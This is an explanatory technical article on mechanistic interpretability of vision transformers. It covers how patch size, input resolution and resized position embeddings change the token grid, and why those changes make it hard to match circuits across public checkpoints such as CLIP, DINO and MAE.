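# Patch size and input resolution as obstacles to matching circuits across vision transformers

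## Background: vision transformers, circuits and what it means to match them

A vision transformer is a neural network that cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a sequence, as a language model does with words. Laboratories train these networks to name objects, match images with captions or fill in hidden parts of an image, and many publish the trained weights as checkpoints that anyone can download. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what such a network computes internally. One of the main things researchers look for is a circuit, which is a part of the network that suffices for one behaviour, such as recognising a zebra. Researchers who find a circuit in one checkpoint usually want to know whether another checkpoint contains it too. This is harder to determine when the two checkpoints use different patch sizes or image resolutions (height and width in pixels),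 because the patches in one do not correspond to the patches in the other.

### The parts of a vision transformer

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, an architecture from machine translation, to images with as few changes as possible. The model cuts an image into non-overlapping square patches, and the side of a patch in pixels is the patch size, p. It flattens each patch into a list of p × p × 3 numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, and multiplies the list by a learned matrix. The result is the patch's token, a vector of fixed length (768 numbers in the "Base" size of the model). With p = 16, an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives a 14 by 14 grid of tokens.

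The token does not yet encode where the patch was in the image, so the model adds a position embedding, a learned vector for each place in the sequence. At the start of training, these vectors hold no information about rows and columns, so the network has to learn the layout of the image from data. The model also puts a class token, which represents no patch, at the start of the sequence. Its final state usually serves as the summary of the image, and a classifier uses it to predict the label.

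The sequence then goes through a stack of blocks, each containing an attention layer and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small two-layer network that processes every token separately. Information passes between tokens only in the attention layers. Each attention layer has several heads. For each receiving token, a head compares that token's query vector with every token's key vector, turns the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors. A token can therefore draw on any part of the image in any attention layer. Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Matters*, contrast this with convolutional networks, which build up from small neighbourhoods to the whole image.

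Leaving out a normalisation step before each layer, a block does this to the tokens z:

z′ = z + Attention(z)

z″ = z′ + MLP(z′)

Both lines add to the token's previous state. The running sum is the residual stream, so at any depth a token's state is its original embedding plus everything the heads and MLPs have added so far.

A Base model has 12 blocks with 12 heads each, a Large model has 24 blocks with 16 heads each, and a Huge model has 32 blocks with 16 heads each. In the usual shorthand, B/16 means a Base model with 16-pixel patches. Only the patch-embedding matrix and the position embeddings have shapes that depend on patch size or resolution. B/16 and B/32 models each have 144 heads and 12 MLPs, so it is tempting to pair their components.

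Some newer models also have registers, which are extra learned tokens that represent no patch and are discarded at the output. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) added them in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* after finding outlier patch tokens in DINOv2, a large model trained without labels. Around 2% of its patch tokens had a norm (vector length) roughly ten times that of the others. These outliers sat in areas with little detail, such as plain background, and had lost much of their local information. A linear model recovered a token's position 22.8% of the time for outliers and 41.7% for ordinary tokens. Yet a classifier given a single outlier token reached 79.1% on an aircraft-recognition benchmark, against 17.1% with a single ordinary patch token. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. When they retrained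 with registers, the outliers disappeared, and one register was enough to remove them.

Adding registers may not require retraining. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the outliers to a sparse set of neurons and reports comparable performance from registers added only at test time. It is less clear whether registers take over the outliers' role. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) reports that in DINOv2, register features align more with high-level visual concepts, and outlier features more with texture and structure. Papers also define outliers differently. Darcet and colleagues picked a cutoff by hand and warned that it can vary across models, while *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) counts the top 2% of norms in each model as outliers, which guarantees finding some in every model. Pairing a storage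 token in one model with its counterpart in another requires settling on a definition first.

### Circuits, activation patching and faithfulness

Because every component adds to the residual stream, one can split the input of any head or MLP into contributions from the components before it. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) uses this to describe a vision transformer as a directed graph. The nodes are the input, the heads, the MLPs and the output, and an edge from u to v is the contribution of u to what v receives. A circuit is a subset of the edges. The full graph of a Base model has 9,504 edges between heads alone, counting one edge from every head to every head in a later block.

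Vision researchers began studying circuit edges, the connections between a model's components, fairly recently. Earlier work mostly looked for important neurons, channels or features, which shows what matters for a task but not how information moves through the model. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) still describes mechanistic interpretability for vision transformers as emerging.

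The standard way to test a circuit is activation patching. Take a photograph of a zebra on grassland that the model labels correctly. Make a copy in which the zebra is gone and an inpainting program has filled the gap with more grass. Run the model on both images and store what every component adds to the residual stream. Now propose a circuit and run the model as a hybrid, in which the edges inside the circuit carry their values from the zebra photograph and all other edges carry their values from the grass. In symbols, the input to a component v is

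Σ over u of [ i(u,v) · r_u(zebra) + (1 − i(u,v)) · r_u(grass) ]

where r_u is the contribution of component u, and i(u,v) is 1 if the edge belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not. If the output is still "zebra", the chosen edges were enough. To test one edge, switch it from the zebra value to the grass value and see how far the score for "zebra" falls. If the score hardly moves, the edge can go.

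A researcher can change a sentence by swapping one word, but a zebra covers many image patches, so there is no single token to swap. If a black rectangle covered the zebra, the image would be unusual and the model might fail because of the rectangle. Inpainting keeps the second image plausible, but an edge that carries only information about the grass then has much the same value in both runs. Patching that edge changes little, so the test leaves it out of the circuit. The resulting circuit accounts for the difference between the two images, and a different second image could give a different circuit.

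Faithfulness measures how much of the behaviour remains when only the circuit is left to do its work. Żukowska and colleagues call a circuit faithful if

M(whole model) − M(circuit) ≤ ε

where M is a measure of performance on the task, such as accuracy, and ε is the loss one is prepared to accept. Suppose a model labels 100 zebra photographs correctly and the hybrid run labels 95 of them correctly. With a tolerance of five percentage points the circuit passes. It need not be the only one that does: repeated searches for the same class in the same model gave Żukowska and colleagues circuits that overlapped without coinciding.

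### What a match between two models claims

A one-to-one match pairs each component or connection of one model's circuit with exactly one in the other's. This is a strong claim, because two models can both recognise zebras, and even arrange images in similar ways internally, yet compute the answer differently. A match requires that for each head in the first circuit, the second has a head that moves the same kind of information between corresponding parts of the image, and that the connections between the paired heads also correspond. Heads have to be paired by what they do rather than by their numbering, since swapping two heads within a block, along with their weights, leaves the model's function unchanged.

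There is some reason to expect different vision transformers to have matching heads. Walmer and colleagues compared six B/16 models with different training objectives and found "offset local heads" in all of them. For each token, such a head draws mostly on a neighbouring position in one fixed direction, such as just above. They argue that a vision transformer needs these heads because nothing else in its design lets it check whether one feature lies beside another in a particular arrangement. Their evidence is attention maps averaged over 5,000 images, which show where the heads draw information from but not whether later components use it in the same way. A circuit match would require both. Patch size also complicates the comparison. One token up is 16 pixels in a B/16 model and 8 pixels in a B/8 model, so a B/8 head with the same pattern on the token grid moves information half as far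 across the image, and it is not obvious whether to count it as the same head.

Matching circuits across models helps show whether a circuit is general. A circuit from one checkpoint may reflect something that any network must do to recognise objects, or it may be a by-product of how that network was trained. Finding the same circuit in a model with a different training objective makes the first explanation more likely. Matching also matters in practice because Żukowska and colleagues used circuits to make a CLIP model less prone to misclassify a picture because of text pasted over it, and someone using a different model would want to know whether to look for the same edges.

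### Training objectives and public checkpoints

Six training objectives come up repeatedly in such comparisons. A supervised model learns to predict labels that people have assigned to images. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) trained CLIP on 400 million image–text pairs to pick out which caption belongs to which image. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, which uses neither labels nor captions. In DINO, a student network learns to reproduce the output of a teacher network on different crops of the same image, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's past weights. *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Chen, Xie and He, 2021) tested MoCo v3, which learns to tell altered views of one image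 from views of other images.

The remaining two objectives, MAE and BEiT, hide part of the image. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) removed 75% of the patches and trained the network to reconstruct the missing pixels using a decoder, which they discarded after training. In *BEiT*, Bao, Dong and colleagues (2021) masked about 40% of the patches and trained the network to predict which of 8,192 discrete codes a separate tokenizer had given to each masked part of the image. In both cases, changing the patch size also changes the training task. An MAE model with larger patches, for example, has to fill in larger squares.

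Ideally one would compare models that differ in objective and in nothing else. Public checkpoints often look more like these four:

| Checkpoint | Training data | Blocks × heads | Patch size | Token grid at 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP L/14 | 400 million captioned images | 24 × 16 | 14 | 16 × 16 |
| MAE H/14 | ImageNet-1k, no labels | 32 × 16 | 14 | 16 × 16 |
| DINO B/8 | ImageNet, no labels | 12 × 12 | 8 | 28 × 28 |
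| Supervised B/32 | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet-1k, with labels | 12 × 12 | 32 | 7 × 7 |

No two rows differ only in training objective. DINO B/8 and supervised B/32 have the same number of heads, but DINO's patches have one-sixteenth the area. CLIP L/14 and MAE H/14 share a patch size but have 384 and 512 heads. If a researcher finds a circuit in one of these models but not in another, the cause may be the objective, the patch size, the model size or the data. A match is easier to interpret, because a circuit that appears in both models despite these differences probably does not depend much on any of them. Researchers studying training objectives most need to explain the failures, and they cannot do so with checkpoints like these.

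The outlier tokens in DINOv2 show how hard it is to separate the effects of training method, model size and patch size. Darcet and colleagues first compare a DINO B/16 model, which has no outliers, with a DINOv2 g/14 model ("giant", with 40 blocks), which has them. These models differ in all three respects. Darcet and colleagues then tested DINOv2 models of six sizes and found outliers only in the three largest, which suggests that model size matters. But OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, and DeiT-III, a supervised model, already have outliers at Base size, so the training method seems to matter too. Darcet and colleagues write that they could not fully determine which aspects of training produce the outliers, even though the outliers are visible in a plot of vector lengths, without any search for circuits.

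## How patch size and resolution change the token grid

### Counting tokens

An image of h by w pixels, cut into patches of side p, gives

number of patches = floor(h/p) × floor(w/p)

where "floor" means rounding down to a whole number. The rounding matters only when the patches do not fill the image exactly. With p = 15, for example, a 224-pixel image has room for 14 patches a side, which leaves a strip 14 pixels wide that no token covers. The common patch sizes all divide 224:

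| Patch size | Token grid | Patches | Token pairs | Pixels per patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 7 × 7 | 49 | 2,401 | 1,024 |
| 16 | 14 × 14 | 196 | 38,416 | 256 |
| 14 | 16 × 16 | 256 | 65,536 | 196 |
| 8 | 28 × 28 | 784 | 614,656 | 64 |

For each image, each head computes one attention weight per pair of patches. Halving the patch size gives four times as many patches and sixteen times as many pairs.

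The token count, N, is slightly higher than the number of patches. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) gives it as HW/p² + 1, where the 1 is the class token. Registers add a few more tokens. The number of these extra tokens stays the same when the grid becomes finer, so the class token is one of 50 tokens in a B/32 model and one of 785 in a B/8 model.

A model may also train on more than one grid size. DINOv2 uses 14-pixel patches and trains on two 224-pixel crops and eight 98-pixel crops of each image, which give 16 by 16 and 7 by 7 grids.

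### Three ways to change the grid

Take a 224-pixel photograph in which a zebra fills a square of 112 by 112 pixels, and a model with 16-pixel patches. If the square lines up with the grid, the zebra covers 7 × 7 = 49 patches. One can now make the patches smaller, make the image larger, or scale both together:

| | Starting point | Smaller patch, same image | Larger image, same patch | Both doubled |
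|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image size / patch size | 224 / 16 | 224 / 8 | 448 / 16 | 448 / 32 |
| Patches | 196 | 784 | 784 | 196 |
| Pixels per patch | 256 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Patches on the zebra | 49 | 196 | 196 | 49 |
| Detail in the image | as in 224 pixels | the same | more, if the original photograph has it | more, if the original photograph has it |
| Weights that change shape | none | patch embedding, position embeddings | position embeddings | patch embedding |

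Using a smaller patch does not change the image. *FlexiViT* (Beyer, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) describes it as purely a change to the model, whereas changing the image size can alter how much information the model receives. An 8×8-pixel patch holds 192 numbers and a 16×16-pixel patch holds 768, so models with these patch sizes need different patch-embedding matrices.

When the image grows and the patch size stays the same, the old matrix still fits. Each patch covers a smaller part of the scene, so each object spans more patches. *SapiensID* (2025), a paper on recognising people, notes that a smaller face covers fewer tokens and so yields less detail. Training images already show objects at many sizes, so an enlarged object is less unfamiliar to the model than a new patch size would be. In *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, Touvron, Cord and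 colleagues (2020) raised the resolution of their supervised Base model, DeiT-B, from 224 to 384 pixels, which increased the number of patches from 196 to 576. They had to adapt only the position embeddings. After further training at the new size, the model's accuracy on ImageNet, the standard test of object recognition, rose from 81.8% to 83.1%.

Raising the input resolution stops adding detail once it reaches the size of the original file. *Scaling Laws in Patchification* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average ImageNet photograph is about 490 by 430 pixels. Shrinking it to 224 pixels loses detail, and using 448 pixels recovers much of it. Beyond that, resizing only interpolates between existing pixels.

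Enlarging the image and patch by the same factor keeps the token grid unchanged, and each token describes the same part of the scene with more pixels. In *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches*, Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024) instead shrank both, reducing the image from 224 pixels to 14 and the patch from 16 pixels to 1 while keeping a Base model at 196 patches. Accuracy hardly changed at first and then fell sharply. They report that extra detail starts to help less once the image is about 112 pixels wide.

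The weights that change shape are a small part of the network. A Base model has roughly 85 million weights in all. Increasing the patch size from p = 8 to p = 32 grows the patch embedding from about 0.15 million weights to 2.4 million and, at 224 pixels, shrinks the position embeddings from 0.6 million to 0.04 million.

### Grids that nest and grids that do not

Comparing two models patch by patch requires knowing which patches in one model cover the same area as a patch in the other. This is easy with patch sizes of 8 and 16 pixels. Every 16-pixel boundary is also an 8-pixel boundary, so each 16-pixel patch contains exactly four 8-pixel patches. Similarly, each 32-pixel patch contains exactly sixteen 8-pixel patches.

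Patches of 14 and 16 pixels are almost the same size, but their boundaries rarely line up. On a 224-pixel image, the interior grid lines fall at multiples of 14 for one grid and multiples of 16 for the other. The least common multiple of 14 and 16 is 112, so the grids share only one interior line in each direction, through the middle of the image.

Consider the 16 columns of the finer grid. The first runs from pixel 0 to 14 and lies inside the first 16-pixel column. The second runs from 14 to 28 and crosses the line at 16, so 2 of its 14 pixels fall in one large column and 12 in the next. Continuing across the image, only columns 1, 8, 9 and 16 lie inside a single large column, and the other 12 each cross a line. The rows behave in the same way. Of the 256 small patches:

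- 4 × 4 = 16 lie inside one large patch,
- 2 × 4 × 12 = 96 straddle two,
- 12 × 12 = 144 straddle four.

More than half of the 14-pixel patches therefore mix material from four 16-pixel patches. Every 16-pixel patch overlaps exactly four 14-pixel patches and wholly contains at most one of them. If a head in a B/16 model attends to the patch with the zebra's eye, the corresponding head in a B/14 model might attend to any of several patches that each hold part of the eye. A researcher can divide the attention among these patches by area, but each token is a single vector for its whole patch and doesn't separate the content on either side of a grid line.

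DINO B/8 and CLIP L/14 share three interior grid lines in each direction, at 56, 112 and 168 pixels, while CLIP L/14 and a supervised B/32 model share none.

Feeding the two models images of different sizes avoids the misalignment. *DINOv3* (2025), which presents DINOv2's successor, compares models on segmentation (labelling each pixel with the kind of thing it shows) using 448-pixel images for 14-pixel patches and 512-pixel images for 16-pixel patches. Both give a 32 by 32 grid, so each token covers the same fraction of the scene in both models. The grids also matched in training, where DINOv3 used 256-pixel images with 16-pixel patches and DINOv2 used 224-pixel images with 14-pixel patches. The patches still differ in the number of pixels they hold, with 256 in each 16-pixel patch and 196 in each 14-pixel patch.

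Some comparisons give models different numbers of patches. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) uses 504-pixel images for models with 14-pixel patches and 512-pixel images for the rest. The images are nearly equal in size, but the first group of models receives 1,296 patches per image and the second receives 1,024.

### Accuracy and cost

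Patch size also affects a model's accuracy and the compute it uses. Beyer and colleagues cite a ViT-B/8 with 85.6% accuracy on ImageNet and a ViT-B/32 with 79.1%. They have nearly the same number of parameters, 85 million and 87 million, but the ViT-B/8 uses 156 GFLOPs (billions of arithmetic operations) per image and the ViT-B/32 uses 8.6.

That is 18 times the computation for 16 times the patches, far less than the 256-fold rise in token pairs, because a block does most of its computation on each token separately. With vectors of length D, each token takes about 12D² multiplications in the MLP and in the matrices that produce queries, keys, values and outputs. Comparing the token with all N tokens and summing their values takes another 2ND. In a Base model D is 768, so the second term is about 1% of the total at N = 49 and 15% at N = 784. The two terms become equal only at N = 6D, or 4,608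 tokens. Even so, Wang and colleagues estimate that one training pass through ImageNet with DeiT-Base takes about five times as long with 8-pixel patches as with 16-pixel ones, and about 2,700 times as long with single pixels.

A finer grid gives the model more tokens, each covering a smaller part of the image. The extra tokens help very little unless they carry new information. Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of token count by taking a DeiT-Base with 16-pixel patches on 128-pixel images and interpolating between its 64 patch tokens to make 256, which raised accuracy from 78.1% to 78.2%. Using 8-pixel patches instead to get 256 tokens raised it to 81.0%.

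Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to information that large patches compress away. This is a little too strong for 16-pixel patches in a Base model, where the embedding maps 768 numbers to 768 numbers and need not lose any information. A 32-pixel patch has 3,072 numbers, so embedding it in the same width must lose some. At 16 pixels, the difficulty may come more from representing the whole patch with one vector, because attention can then move the patch's contents only as a unit.

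Their main experiment trained DeiT-Base from scratch for each combination of image and patch size, which makes it possible to see the three kinds of change side by side:

| Patches | Accuracy with 64-pixel images | Accuracy with 128-pixel images |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 68.2% (patch 16) | – |
| 64 | 76.9% (patch 8) | 78.1% (patch 16) |
| 256 | 80.1% (patch 4) | 81.0% (patch 8) |
| 1,024 | 80.8% (patch 2) | 82.3% (patch 4) |
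| 4,096 | 81.3% (patch 1) | 82.9% (patch 2) |

Moving down a column shrinks the patches on the same image. Moving across a row enlarges the image and patches together, which raises accuracy by 0.9 to 1.6 points. Enlarging the image from 64 to 128 pixels with 16-pixel patches raises accuracy by 9.9 points, 8.7 from the finer grid and 1.2 from the added detail. These images are small, though, and the gains shrink as the starting point improves. At 224 pixels, moving DeiT-Base from 16-pixel to 8-pixel patches adds 1.7 points.

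Results on medical images are less regular. In *Effect of Patch Size on Fine-Tuning Vision Transformers*, Dehghan, Woitek and Mahbod (2026) fine-tuned a Small model (12 blocks with 6 heads each), pretrained on ImageNet, on 12 medical datasets, seven of 2D images and five of 3D scans. The images were 28 pixels on a side and the patches were 28, 14, 7, 4, 2 or 1, so each 2D image gave between 1 and 784 patches. They ran each experiment three times and measured balanced accuracy, which averages the success rate over the classes so that a common class does not dominate.

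On the five larger two-dimensional datasets, balanced accuracy averaged 79.33% with 2-pixel patches and 70.31% with 28-pixel patches. The largest gap was 12.78 points, on abdominal CT images. For the three-dimensional scans, the average fell from 66.96% at patch size 1 to 56.61% at patch size 7 and stayed near that level for larger patches. On scans of brain vessels, accuracy was 23.78 points higher at patch size 1 than at patch size 14.

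The two smallest 2D datasets, of breast ultrasound and retinal photographs, showed no clear trend with patch size. Dehghan and colleagues attribute this to the small number of training images (546 and 1,080). But small patches helped on all five 3D datasets, which have only 1,027 to 1,335 training scans each, so a shortage of data cannot be the whole explanation.

Their test at 224 pixels is more relevant to public checkpoints. With the abdominal CT images and a Tiny model, accuracy was highest with 4-pixel patches, at 77.77%, and fell to 71.99% with 1-pixel patches. Smaller patches did not help within the range that public models use, where accuracy was 77.21% at patch size 32, 77.01% at 16, 75.72% at 14 and 75.84% at 8. This is one dataset, and the model started from weights trained on another grid, but the result shows that the ImageNet ranking may not carry over to another task.

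Smaller patches can even stop a model from learning. *Neural Networks for Predicting Permeability Tensors of 2D Porous Media* (2025) trained vision transformers to predict how fluid flows through a porous material from 128-pixel black-and-white images. The models learned the task with 16-pixel patches but failed with 8-pixel patches. According to the paper, a small patch of a two-colour image contains too little information to learn from.

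### Why unequal accuracy can change a circuit

A difference in accuracy can make two models' circuits differ even if patch size has no other effect. Suppose a B/8 model labels 95 of 100 zebra photographs correctly and a B/32 model labels 80, and a researcher searches each model for a circuit that labels at most five fewer correctly. The B/8 circuit has to get at least 90 photographs right, and the B/32 circuit only 75. The additional photographs are probably harder, perhaps because the zebra is small or half hidden, and the B/8 circuit may need extra heads for them. Those heads would look like an effect of patch size, although a B/32 model with better training might have them too.

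Given the ImageNet figures above, B/8 must be right and B/32 wrong on at least 6.5% of the images. On those images, any circuit that activation patching finds in B/32 explains a mistake. The vessel scans are an extreme case. The model with 14-pixel patches reached 55.89% on a two-class task, where guessing gives 50%, so it hardly has a behaviour for a circuit to explain.

The attention maps that Dehghan and colleagues publish have a similar problem. They chose images that the model with 28-pixel patches got wrong and the model with 2-pixel patches got right, and report that attention was uniform in the first model and focused in the second. Since every example pairs a failure with a success, the maps cannot separate the effect of patch size from the effect of being wrong. The first model's maps would be uniform anyway, because a 28-pixel patch covers the whole image and a map with one patch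 can only be uniform.

Using only images that both models label correctly removes part of the problem, but the models may still differ in how far the score for "zebra" exceeds the score for the next label. If removing an edge lowers the "zebra" score by the same amount in both, the label may change only in the model with the smaller margin. A search based on accuracy would then keep the edge in that model's circuit and drop it from the other's. Using only these images also excludes many where fine detail matters, because B/32 mislabels them.

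A useful control would be a second B/8 model with the same accuracy as B/32, such as an earlier checkpoint from the same training run. If its circuit differs from the finished B/8 circuit as much as the B/32 circuit does, accuracy alone could explain the difference between the B/8 and B/32 circuits. The control is imperfect because a partly trained network may differ from a finished one in ways other than accuracy.

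## Position embeddings on a new token grid

A B/16 model trained on 224-pixel images has 196 learned position vectors for its patches and one for the class token. On a 28 by 28 grid, the same model needs 784 position vectors for its patches. The source of the extra vectors matters for circuits, because a head that attends to a neighbouring patch can locate it only through position information.

### Resizing a learned table

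Dosovitskiy and colleagues resized the table as one would resize a photograph, and this is still the usual method. Going from 14 by 14 to 28 by 28 takes four steps:

1. Set aside the class token's vector, which has no place on the grid.
2. Arrange the other 196 vectors in 14 rows and 14 columns. The result is like a small image with 768 channels instead of three.
3. Enlarge each channel to 28 by 28 by interpolation.
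4. Flatten the result into 784 vectors and put the class token's vector back at the front.

Interpolation makes each new position vector a weighted average of old ones. Along one row, doubling the grid replaces each old token with two new ones, centred a quarter of the old token's width to either side of its centre. With bilinear interpolation, each new vector is three quarters of the nearest old vector and one quarter of the next nearest. Applying this to both rows and columns gives weights of 9/16, 3/16, 3/16 and 1/16 on four old vectors, so no new vector exactly matches an old one. Bicubic interpolation, the more common choice, uses sixteen old vectors and gives some of them small negative weights.

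The resized table preserves position as a fraction of the image. A token a quarter of the way across the new grid gets roughly the vector used a quarter of the way across the old grid. The procedure is the same whether smaller patches or a larger image made the grid finer.

If the model then trains at the new size, the rest of the network can adapt to the averaged vectors, as DeiT-B did at 384 pixels. FlexiViT resizes an underlying 7 by 7 table throughout training, so its network never depends on a single grid. If a researcher resizes a checkpoint's table only to match another model's grid, without further training, the network does not adapt to the new vectors.

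### Why averaging weakens the position signal

An average of vectors that point in different directions is shorter than the vectors. If two neighbouring position vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, three quarters of one plus a quarter of the other has length √(9/16 + 1/16), or about 0.79. The variance of the table's entries shrinks for the same reason. If neighbouring entries are independent, bilinear interpolation with these weights multiplies the variance by 9/16 + 1/16 = 0.625 along one axis, and by about 0.39 along both.

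Kim and Kim (2024) call this ratio k in *Configuring Data Augmentations to Reduce Variance Shift in Positional Embedding*. They measured 0.39 for bilinear interpolation and 0.73 for bicubic. Copying the nearest old vector leaves the variance unchanged (k = 1), but they found it performs poorly. Copying also gives four neighbouring tokens the same position vector, so the position vectors cannot distinguish them.

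The loss of variance matters because the first block begins by normalising the sum of each token's patch embedding and position embedding. After normalisation, only the relative size of the two parts counts. If the position part has shrunk, the model receives a weaker position signal than it did in training. Kim and Kim therefore multiply the resized table by 1/√k, which is 1.17 for bicubic interpolation. This needs no retraining. They tested it on models trained at 224 pixels, with these ImageNet accuracies:

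| Image size | Token grid | B/16, resized table | B/16, rescaled | L/16, resized table | L/16, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 14 × 14 | 84.53% | 84.34% | 85.83% | 85.57% |
| 288 | 18 × 18 | 84.81% | 84.85% | 86.29% | 86.38% |
| 480 | 30 × 30 | 81.54% | 82.10% | 84.03% | 84.16% |
| 864 | 54 × 54 | 61.33% | 67.28% | 75.28% | 75.66% |

At 224 pixels the table needs no resizing, so there is no lost variance to restore, and rescaling slightly lowers accuracy. At 480 pixels, rescaling recovers 0.56 of the 2.99 points that the Base model lost, or about a fifth. In segmentation, it raises the usual overlap score by 0.59 points on LoveDA, a set of aerial images, and by 0.11 on two other datasets. LoveDA is the only one of the three that requires stretching the table in both directions.

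Variance probably doesn't fully explain these gains. The correction is 1.17 at every size, yet the Base model's gain rises from 0.04 points at 288 pixels to 5.95 at 864. The measured k for bilinear interpolation is also almost exactly what we would expect if neighbouring vectors were independent, but in a trained table they are often similar. If their correlation were 0.9, bilinear interpolation along one axis would keep 96% of the variance, leaving little to correct. Perhaps a stronger position signal helps when there are more tokens to tell apart.

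The length of the position embedding vectors can affect accuracy even when the model is fine-tuned. In *Conditional Positional Encodings for Vision Transformers*, Chu, Tian and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a small DeiT model at 384 pixels and used bicubic interpolation because it roughly preserves the vectors' length. They report that accuracy otherwise dropped by more than 6%.

### Repeated patterns in Hiera

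Interpolation can also fail because of the values in the position table. *Window Attention Is Bugged* (2023) describes one such failure in Hiera, a vision transformer that merges tokens as it gets deeper. In its early layers, Hiera restricts attention to windows of 8 by 8 tokens, and every window uses the same weights. During training, Hiera's 56 by 56 position table came to repeat an 8 by 8 pattern aligned with the windows.

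Increasing the image size from 224 to 256 pixels makes the grid 64 by 64. Interpolation stretches the pattern's seven repeats across 64 tokens, making each about 9.1 tokens wide. The windows are still 8 tokens wide, so each begins at a different point in the pattern. A Large model fine-tuned at 256 pixels reached 85.2% on ImageNet, compared with 85.6% at 224 pixels, although fine-tuning on larger images normally raises accuracy.

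The remedy is to sum two learned position embedding tables, an 8 by 8 table repeated in every window and a 7 by 7 table stretched over the whole image. With this change, the Large model reached 85.7% at 224 pixels and 86.0% at 256.

The repetition was much stronger after MAE training than after supervised training. *Window Attention Is Bugged* suggests this is because MAE deletes most windows during training, which encourages the model to treat all windows alike. So the same resizing can affect the tables of two models with the same architecture differently, depending on their training objectives. The accuracy loss was similar in this case, though, as a supervised Base model also lost 0.4 points.

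A plain vision transformer has no attention windows, but adding them later can misalign them with the position embeddings. ViTDet, an object detector, takes a model trained on a 14 by 14 grid and runs it on much larger images with 14 by 14 windows. Interpolating the position embedding table to the larger grid leaves each window with only part of the table, although the attention weights learned to work with all of it. Repeating the original table in each window, instead of interpolating it, raised detection scores by 0.4 points in a version without other position embeddings.

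Interpolation assumes that position embeddings encode position as a fraction of the whole image. In Hiera, part of the embedding table encoded position within a window, counted in tokens, and that part should not have been interpolated.

### How accuracy changes on an unseen grid

In an early test, Chu and colleagues took models trained at 224 pixels and ran them at 384 without retraining, which changes the token grid from 14 by 14 to 24 by 24. DeiT-Base's accuracy fell from 81.8% to 79.7%, while that of their own Base model, which used conditional position encodings, rose from 81.9% to 82.3%.

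Conditional encodings replace the table of position embeddings with a 3 by 3 convolution, which runs over the token grid and adds to each token a signal computed from its neighbours. The convolution pads the border with zeros, which gives tokens near the edge information about their position, and it works on a grid of any size. On larger images, the accuracy of a tiny DeiT with no position embeddings rose from 68.2% to 68.6%, while that of the same model with a learned table fell from 72.2% to 71.2%. The larger images were therefore not harmful in themselves, and the loss probably came from resizing the learned embeddings.

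Those figures are from 2021, and the models that Kim and Kim tested lost less accuracy. Their B/16 model scored 84.5% at 224 pixels and 84.2% at 352. Training recipes changed between these tests, so a fair comparison of position schemes has to use the same recipe for each.

In *LookHere*, Fuller, Kyrollos and colleagues (2024) compared position schemes. They trained B/16 models from scratch on ImageNet at 224 pixels, with eight training configurations for each scheme, and tested the best model for each on larger images. At 448 pixels, the grid is 28 by 28.

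| Scheme | Source of positions on a larger grid | 224 pixels | 448 pixels | 1,024 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned table | interpolation | 79.45% | 77.52% | 55.67% |
| Fixed sinusoids | interpolation | 79.05% | 77.12% | 53.71% |
| Factorized | interpolation of row and column tables | 79.86% | 76.98% | 50.46% |
| Fourier features | fractional coordinates | 79.69% | 77.47% | 54.58% |
| Learned relative biases | interpolation | 79.86% | 75.40% | 36.80% |
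| Distance penalties (ALiBi) | distance in tokens, retuned | 79.54% | 79.63% | 63.62% |
| Rotary | distance in tokens, retuned | 80.38% | 80.47% | 51.41% |
| LookHere, 45° view | distance in tokens and fixed directions, retuned | 81.06% | 82.19% | 73.15% |

The first four schemes add a position vector to each token at the input. Fixed sinusoids compute the vector from sine and cosine waves of different wavelengths. The factorized scheme comes from NaViT, a 2023 model for images of any shape. This scheme learns one vector per row and one per column and adds the two for each token, so a 14 by 14 grid needs 28 vectors instead of 196. Fourier features pass a token's coordinates, as fractions of the image, through a small network that computes the vector.

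Fourier features need no interpolation, yet they lost 2.2 points at 448 pixels, slightly more than the learned table. The shrinking of vectors under interpolation therefore cannot be the main reason for the drop. A network trained on 14 columns was not trained on the intermediate positions of a 28-column grid, even if a formula or a resizing program fills them in smoothly.

The other four schemes act on the attention scores. Learned relative biases add a trained number to the score for each possible offset between two tokens. ALiBi lowers the score in proportion to distance, at a different rate in each head. LookHere also penalises distance, and it restricts eight of a Base model's twelve heads in each layer to fixed directions, such as up or down-left. The narrowest version gives each directed head a 45-degree field of view.

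Public checkpoints differ much more than the models in this controlled test. Fuller and colleagues also tested a Large model of BEiT v2, the successor to BEiT, and OpenAI's CLIP L/14, both further trained on labelled images. At 224 pixels the two were almost equally accurate, at 87.97% and 87.93%. At 448 pixels, which doubles each model's grid in both directions, BEiT v2 fell to 60.80% and CLIP only to 87.02%. Anyone who found different circuits in the two models at 448 pixels would be comparing a badly degraded model with a nearly intact one, and could mistake the difference for an effect of the training objective.

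Recent models still use resized tables, sometimes alongside another scheme. *Teacher-Guided Causal Interventions for Image Denoising* (2026) interpolates a table and also adds conditional encodings in every block. *VariViT* (2026), a model for tumour scans of different sizes, avoids interpolation by computing sinusoidal embeddings for the largest grid and cropping the centre for smaller ones, so neighbouring tokens always have the same spacing.

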